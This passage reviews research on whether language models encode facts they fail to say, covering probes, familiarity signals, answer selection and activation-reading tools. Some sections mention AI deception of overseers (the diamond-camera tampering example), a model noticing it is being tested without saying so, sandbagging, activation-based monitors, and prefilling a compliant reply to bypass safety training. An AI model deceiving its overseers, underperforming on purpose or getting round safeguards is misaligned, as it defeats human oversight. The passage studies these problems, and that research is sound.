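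The gap between familiarity and factual knowledge is clearest in small models. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?", covering famous, obscure and invented athletes, writers, musicians and cities. In every model, a probe could separate famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 before the model began its answer. Simpler measures, based on how concentrated the model's activity was, separated famous names from obscure real ones almost as well, so the models were not just detecting odd-looking invented names.

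Brzezinka also had each model describe each of 42 famous athletes five times. The table shows how many athletes each model described correctly, first when every answer had to be free of errors and then when answers needed only the main facts.

| Model | No errors in five answers | Main facts right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
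| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The strict standard was somewhat unfair because it penalised answers that ran into the length limit. But the smallest model did badly by both standards, even though its hidden states distinguished famous names almost perfectly. A typical error was to identify an athlete correctly and then add an invented title.

The models made almost no use of this information when deciding whether to answer. In 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who do not exist, the models refused twice and hedged once. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that models differ widely in how often they refuse. Across a panel of models, refusals became rarer as names became better known, but some models never refused and always produced a confident biography. A model's failure to express doubt is therefore weak evidence that it recognises a name.

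A misleading pattern can have the same effect as a familiar name. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of spurious correlations in what models learned about people. As the correlations grew stronger, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and invented more answers. They also became less accurate about people they did know, mainly because they declined too many of those questions.

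Familiarity scores still evidently contain some information about what a particular model has learned, beyond how famous a subject is, even if that information concerns the subject as a whole. In the study of 12 models, Brzezinka compared the scores with Wikipedia page views for 1,200 Polish people and places. The scores rose with page views in models that had extra training on Polish text, but hardly at all in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on Polish raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36. The score also helped predict the errors of two models after Brzezinka controlled for page views and subject type.

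### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Obama's birthplace as an example. A model that has often read "Obama" and "Chicago" together can use that association to answer correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there. If both answers draw on its memory in the same way, its hidden states may look the same. A model that has never read about Brenda Johnston has to guess her birthplace from the form of the sentence.

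To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt, then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

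They then trained or applied several detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC.

| What the detector used | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
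| Hidden state just before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The unassociated errors were easy to detect, but page views alone detected them nearly as well as the model's hidden states. So much of what looks like a model's awareness of its own errors could be a measure of how well known the subject is. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were useless. The hidden states did a little better than chance, so they contain some information about correctness that the subject's fame does not explain.

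Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on its stored knowledge, and only weakly whether the result is true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers selected errors that relied on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. But disrupting the hidden states at the subject's name, or at the end of the prompt, also affected both kinds of answer in much the same way, which follows less directly from the selection.

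Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate the two groups. Training it on associated errors instead raised its refusal rate on new questions of that kind to only 33%.

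These results are discouraging for error detection, but they may be less so for finding unsaid knowledge. Associated errors made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. Calderon and colleagues found that models also encode more facts about popular subjects. So a model that makes an associated error may be more likely than usual to have encoded the right answer too. A signal that the model is drawing on stored knowledge would then be misleading about the answer it gave, but would correctly indicate that it held relevant knowledge. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether the models had encoded the correct answers, so this remains a guess.

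### Predicting another model's success

If a model's judgement reflects private information about its own memory, the model should predict its own success better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict which questions it would answer correctly and which the other would.

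When the models saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's success correctly 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. Neither model had clearly learned anything useful about individual questions, so their similar accuracy is weak evidence against private knowledge.

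When the models also saw the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. A model that knows the right answer can check another answer regardless of which model wrote it.

Their other experiments make a stronger case. They trained the much smaller Qwen3 8B on the right and wrong answers of eight models, including its own. It then judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when they trained it only on its own record. It also judged Llama 3 70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.849, while Llama, without training, judged them with an AUROC of 0.584. The combined record had about eight times as many examples as a single model's, which probably helped. But if these judgements came mainly from private information, adding other models' results should not have helped so much.

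This suggests that when a model fails to recall a fact, an outside model could provide much of the evidence about whether the first model encodes it. The outside model could learn which kinds of fact the first tends to encode and estimate whether the missing answer is among them. This may be a good way to find unsaid knowledge, but the signal would not come from the model that holds it.

### Questions on which two models differ

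Ashuach and colleagues argue that such comparisons can hide private knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics. For each model, they trained probes to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. One probe read the model's own hidden states, and others read those of another model given the same question.

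Any two of these models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions. If a probe on Gemma's hidden states could perfectly predict whether Gemma would be right, it would also correctly predict whether Llama would be right on about 800 of 1,000 questions, even though it contained no information about Llama. Over the full set, it could easily match a probe that reads Llama's own, less clear signal. But it would be wrong on all of the roughly 200 questions where the models differ.

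The researchers therefore trained the probes on all the questions but compared them only on these disagreement subsets. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its success better than another model's did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematical questions, they had no advantage. This makes sense if the difficulty of a mathematical problem is mostly visible in the problem, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model remembers. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew through the later ones, as we would expect if it depends on retrieval.

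The advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues report a gap of about 5%, measured as a share of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score:

gap = (own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

If the best other probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the model's own has 0.525, the gap is 0.025 / 0.50, or 5%. The real values were similar. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3 32B as a source, the own-state probes of the three original models beat the best other probe by 0.015 to 0.034. Their AUROCs, calculated from the published differences and percentages, were about 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers and about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. A signal this weak would be of little use for deciding about a single question.

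The test may also exaggerate how much a model knows about itself. On a disagreement subset, the other model is right exactly when the first one is wrong, so any signs of its own success in its hidden states are misleading about the first model and lower its probe's score. This handicap could account for part of the gap between the two probes. The gap still requires some information specific to one of the models, because judging difficulty from the question would help both probes equally.

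A model's private information could also be greater familiarity with the things a question mentions. Gemma may have been trained on more text about a certain actor than Llama, and so be more likely to answer any question about them. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and gave the model a sentence that only listed them. Probes on the hidden states from these sentences kept 54 to 75% of their advantage over chance on the factual datasets. Much of the ability to predict success therefore comes from the things a question mentions, without the relation it asks about. The researchers ran this control on the full datasets, so it does not show how much of the private advantage comes from familiarity.

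The evidence for private self-knowledge is better outside factual recall. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the original models' decisions on similar cases. The explanations removed 11 to 37% of the prediction errors, and they helped more than explanations from other, sometimes stronger, models that had made the same decision. But these explanations concern how a model used information it was given. A model could describe its criteria well and still be unable to tell whether it knows a name it can't produce.

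### Separating the fact from its subject

Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes to predict correct answers, so the probes share P(IK)'s weakness as a signal of unsaid knowledge. None of these studies looked only at questions the model failed and checked which of the missing facts it had encoded.

Such a test would probably overstate how well familiarity indicates knowledge. For example, a model might fail 200 questions, half of them about familiar people, and indicate that it knows the answer whenever the person is familiar.

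| Subject of the failed question | Fact encoded | Fact not encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar person | 80 | 20 |
| Unfamiliar person | 40 | 60 |

The 120 encoded and 80 unencoded facts make 9,600 pairs. The encoded fact has the higher signal in 80 × 60 = 4,800 pairs, and the two tie in 80 × 20 + 40 × 60 = 4,000. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71. Within each group, familiar or unfamiliar people, it is 0.50. The overall AUROC would therefore look like a respectable feeling of knowing even though the signal would only help someone choose which people to ask about, not choose between two questions about the same person.

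Comparing failed questions about one subject would remove this advantage. WikiProfile allows another comparison because it includes questions about each fact in both directions. A model's training data probably contains more about the band Love and Money than about its bassist, Bobby Paterson. If the model's signal reflects familiarity, it should be stronger when the question names the band and the answer is the bassist than in the reverse direction. A signal that detected the stored connection should depend much less on direction. It could still vary somewhat, because a model may come closer to retrieving the answer in one direction, so the test would work best over many facts, with the better-known name sometimes in the question and sometimes in the answer.

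## Using the signals to find knowledge that answers do not show

Most of the tests described so far rely on an answer key, but people would most like to find out what a model knows when they don't have the answer themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the general form of this problem. Latent knowledge is anything a model knows that its answers don't show, including facts it fails to recall and facts it has no reason to mention.

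Their example is an AI that runs a security system protecting a diamond. Part of the AI is a model that predicts what the camera will show if a planned sequence of actions is carried out. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera so that the predicted video looks fine while a thief takes the diamond. The model must have represented the tampering somewhere, or it couldn't have predicted the video. More cameras would help, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool those too.

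One approach is to give the model a second output, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using simple cases where people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. One is a direct translator, which puts what the model has worked out into human terms, and the other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers agree whenever people can see what happened and differ when the video is misleading, but nobody can supply reliable training examples for the misleading cases. If people also make mistakes in the simple cases, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

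Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they propose training strategies and look for situations in which each would fail. They say they have no good argument that training wouldn't produce a human simulator, but they do not claim that it would.

There is a milder version of this problem with probes for factual knowledge. Researchers train these probes on questions with known answers, then use them on other questions. A probe could learn to detect either what the model represents as true or what a reference work would list, and the training data would hardly distinguish the two. The difference doesn't matter for a question about who made a bus, but it would matter if the reference works were wrong and the model had learned better. Missing facts are also easier to deal with because people can often check a candidate answer, whereas nobody watching the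 misleading video can check where the diamond is.

### Signals that work without the answer

The signals differ in whether they require the right answer to the question at hand.

| Signal | Needs the right answer? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the answer as a cue | Yes | Control over how the reply starts |
| Rank of the right answer among candidates | Yes | Output probabilities or hidden states |
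| Recognition in a list | Yes, to put it in the list | Plausible wrong options |
| Probe score for a candidate answer | No | Hidden states, candidates and a trained probe |
| First-token entropy | No | Output probabilities |
| The model's judgement that it knows | No | Nothing |
| Attribute reports | Only to mark them | Nothing |

Signals that need the correct answer are useful mainly for research. Sok and colleagues note that nobody could use First-Token Cueing in a finished product, because the cue comes from the correct answer. On questions with known answers, such signals can help show which failures involve facts the model holds. This can help researchers test how well a signal that doesn't need the answer picks out those facts.

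Applying that signal to questions without known answers assumes that it will still work on them, just as training a reporter on simple cases assumes that it will work on harder ones. Questions that nobody has answered are probably more obscure than benchmark questions, so a signal that partly measures familiarity may work differently on them. First-token entropy may also detect errors well without helping to choose among those errors.

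### A procedure for failed questions

A practical search would start by finding questions the model has failed. Without an answer key, the candidates are questions the model declines, answers differently across attempts, or starts answering with high uncertainty about the first token. This list will miss errors the model makes confidently every time and include some questions it got right.

The next step is to score each question for partial access. The score could be the model's judgement, in a new conversation, of whether it would recognise the answer. It could also be whether the attributes the model reports contradict the answer it gave, if that proves informative.

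The model then puts extra effort into questions with high scores. It can think for longer or produce many more answers for a probe to choose from. It can also search documents, but a right answer found by searching is not evidence that the model held the fact, because the documents may supply facts it never learned. For the same reason, searching might help just as much on questions with low scores.

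Finally, someone has to check the new answers against an independent source. The score that selected a question can't do this, because a model may be confident that it knows something and still be wrong. A sample of low-scoring questions should also receive the extra effort, to show whether the score helped choose the right questions.

Suppose a model fails 1,000 questions and would get 400 of them right if it thought longer. A signal flags 70% of these recoverable questions and 30% of the other 600.

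| | Recoverable | Not recoverable | Total | Share recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 280 | 180 | 460 | 61% |
| Not flagged | 120 | 420 | 540 | 22% |
| All | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |

Thinking about only the 460 flagged questions recovers 280 answers, whereas thinking about 460 questions chosen at random would recover about 184. But using the signal this way misses the other 120 recoverable answers. Each recovered answer takes about 1.6 attempts among the flagged questions and 4.5 among the rest. The signal therefore affects the decision only if a right answer is worth between 1.6 and 4.5 attempts. The model should think about every failed question if an answer is worth more than that, and none if it is worth less.

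This invented signal has an AUROC of 0.70 and a d′ of 1.05. GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at predicting which trivia questions they answered correctly, which is probably an easier task.

The result also depends heavily on how many failures are recoverable to begin with:

odds after a flag = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)

In the example, the odds rise from 400/600, or 0.67, to 0.67 × 0.7/0.3 = 1.56, which is a probability of 61%. In Calderon and colleagues' data, thinking recovered about 58% of the facts that GPT-5 could not recall directly, but only about 14% for Gemma 3 27B. The same signal would raise these shares to 76% and 28% among flagged questions, so thinking would still fail on most of the questions flagged for Gemma.

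### Choosing among a thousand answers

Gekhman and colleagues tested one form of extra effort on their own questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, then selected each model's answer with the highest probe score. This selection requires no answer key. The table compares its average results over the three models with those of other selection methods.

| Answer chosen | Accuracy |
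|---|---|
| A random sampled answer | 13.3% |
| The greedy answer | 21.2% |
| The most common sampled answer | 22.0% |
| The answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the right answer always among the candidates | 32.0% |
| A right answer whenever the model sampled one | 44.3% |

The probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding, a relative gain of 12%. For 1,000 questions, that means sampling a million answers to get 25 more right. Choosing the most probable answer gave almost half of this gain without a probe. The comparison did not include choosing answers by the model's own verdict, which ranked them better than their probability did, so the probe's advantage may be even smaller.

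Accuracy would have been 52% higher than with greedy decoding if the right answer had always been among the candidates. The models missed the remaining 40% relative gain because they never sampled some right answers that the probe would have chosen.

The bottom row shows a larger loss. The models sampled a right answer to 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked a right answer for only about half of those. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these right answers were guesses. A model that names enough record labels will eventually name the right one, and the probe can't identify it if the model holds no information about which label is right.

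More hidden knowledge did not bring a larger gain in accuracy, either. Gemma had the widest gap in K, but the probe raised its accuracy only from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the narrowest gap and gained 3.3 points. A wide gap in K is a poor guide to how much a user could gain because K gives credit for every pair in which a right answer ranks above a wrong one, whereas selection succeeds only if a right answer ranks first.

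### Detecting an error and repairing it

The worked example assumes that extra effort can only help. This is true if the model got every question on the list wrong, but a list made without an answer key will include some it got right, and more thinking may change a right answer to a wrong one.

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) encountered this problem in mathematics. They stopped a model partway through a solution and had it write several questions about its own reasoning. A probe on the hidden states before and after each question predicted whether the final answer would be right. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, a second model answered the most promising question, and the first model rewrote the doubtful step. The second model was usually a copy of the first, so it had no extra knowledge.

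The probe's predictions were reasonably accurate, but the interventions were as likely to make correct solutions wrong as to fix wrong ones. On 485 competition problems, Qwen3 14B without thinking went from 88.5% to 89.1%, well within the margin of error. Olmo 3 7B rose from 91.2% to 97.0% on the same problems, so the outcome varies between models. Recall of a name might also be easier to improve than a long calculation, since less can go wrong.

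Repair works much better when the researcher has the answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded two models' hidden states while the models reasoned step by step. They then asked each question again, told the model to give only the answer, and replaced its last hidden state with one of the recorded states. On average, 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's recorded states led it to the right answer.

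For each question, the researchers combined the states that produced the right answer and those that didn't into a direction, and turned the model's last hidden state towards it before the model answered. Llama's average accuracy on 25 reasoning tasks rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned step by step. But building the direction requires knowing which states produced the right answer, and the direction may contain much of that answer. When the researchers used one average direction for a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%.

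Someone without the answers could use a probe from this study to choose which recorded state to reuse. The probe learned to tell states that worked from states that didn't, with an average AUROC on new questions of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. It might not work for forgotten facts, though, because AUROC fell to 0.65 and 0.62 when the researchers applied probes to a different type of reasoning.

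### Translating hidden states into text

A probe like the one Gekhman and colleagues used can score only the candidate answers it receives. A tool that read the answer directly from a hidden state could also find answers that the model never samples. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model had learned to play Taboo, a game in which it helps a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the word, "tree", and the model's goal.

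A word that a model is hiding is probably easier to find than one it can't recall. The Taboo model has to represent "tree" to give good hints, while a model that can't name a band's bassist may not represent his name at all until someone supplies it. Gekhman and colleagues' probe worked on hidden states that already included a candidate answer, so its success does not show that the model represented the right name beforehand.

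It can also be hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from a hidden state and answer from that text alone, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for this by giving the translating model the original text without the other model's hidden states. The translating model did just as well on some tasks, so success on those tasks is not evidence that it reads anything private to the other model.

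This problem would be especially awkward for missing facts, because an oracle is a language model that has learned many facts. Suppose a model fails 200 questions, and an oracle reading its hidden states answers 60 of them correctly. If the oracle answers 50 correctly when given only the questions, the hidden states add a net ten correct answers. If the oracle began as a copy of the model, those 50 correct answers would still suggest that the model had encoded the facts, but they would not show that the model's hidden states contained the answers when it failed.

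*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes partial remedies, including better conversational training data, hidden states from several layers and tokens, and a stronger input signal. It predicts larger gains from a better unsupervised task, which wouldn't need people to write the correct answers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) develops such a task. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns a hidden state into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original, so a useful description has to contain information about that state. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand,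 but they became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested.

The researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. So translation can reveal some information that a model leaves out of its replies. But a model can infer from the conversation that it is being tested, whereas it has to recall a missing name from memory.

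A simpler tool, such as the Jacobian lens, would be less likely to supply facts of its own. The lens is a linear map, fitted separately for each layer, that turns a hidden state into words for the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar hidden states and mostly discarding the groups that give poor readings. Their version revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the results as preliminary. If such a lens showed the correct name while the model was giving a wrong one, that would be fairly direct evidence of partial access.

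Anthropic now runs monitors based partly on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are increasingly needed because models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

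A tool that searches for missing facts doesn't need to be as reliable as a monitor. If the tool suggests a wrong name, someone wastes a few minutes checking it, but a monitor that misses dangerous behaviour could allow serious harm. Even a search tool that was right one time in five might be useful for facts that are easy to check.

### Telling inability from withholding

Finding that a model holds an answer does not explain why the model didn't give it. A model may reply "I don't know" because it can't retrieve a name or because it is following an instruction to keep the name secret. Models can also deliberately perform below their ability, which can look like a failure of memory from the answers alone.

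Many of the signals can't distinguish a model that can't recall a name from one that is withholding it. Either model might recognise the name in a list, and a probe might score the name highly in both. A first-token cue might also work on both. Sok and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting a model's reply with a few tokens of a compliant answer was enough to bypass its safety training. So if a cue brings out an answer, the model may have remembered it or may have stopped withholding it.

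Other observations should differ, at least in clear cases.

| Observation | If the model can't retrieve the answer | If it withholds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else asks, or gives another reason for asking | Little change | The answer may appear |
| Some facts are much rarer than others | More failures on rare facts | Failures depend on topic or instructions |
| The question runs in the opposite direction | Often a large change | Little change if both directions reveal the secret |
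| A tool reads the hidden states before anyone supplies a candidate | The answer is often absent | The answer is more likely to be present |

No single row would be conclusive. Rewording a question can help a model remember the answer as well as persuade it to give it, so a researcher should also try rewordings that don't change who is asking or why. Failure to answer questions about rare facts is ambiguous too. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal is weaker for familiar names, so a model could decline questions about obscure people even when it could have produced the answers, which would be neither a failure of retrieval nor a decision to keep a secret. It is also inconclusive if the answer seems to be absent from the hidden states, because the tool may have missed it, or the model may withhold a whole topic without ever retrieving the particular fact.

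A better test would compare silences whose causes are known. Researchers could train a model to withhold some facts that it reliably recalls, then compare these with facts of similar popularity that it has encoded but can't recall. They could then measure how well each observation separates the two groups. The training might leave traces that make the withheld facts unusually easy to spot, so the researchers should also test a model that withholds facts only because of an instruction in its prompt.
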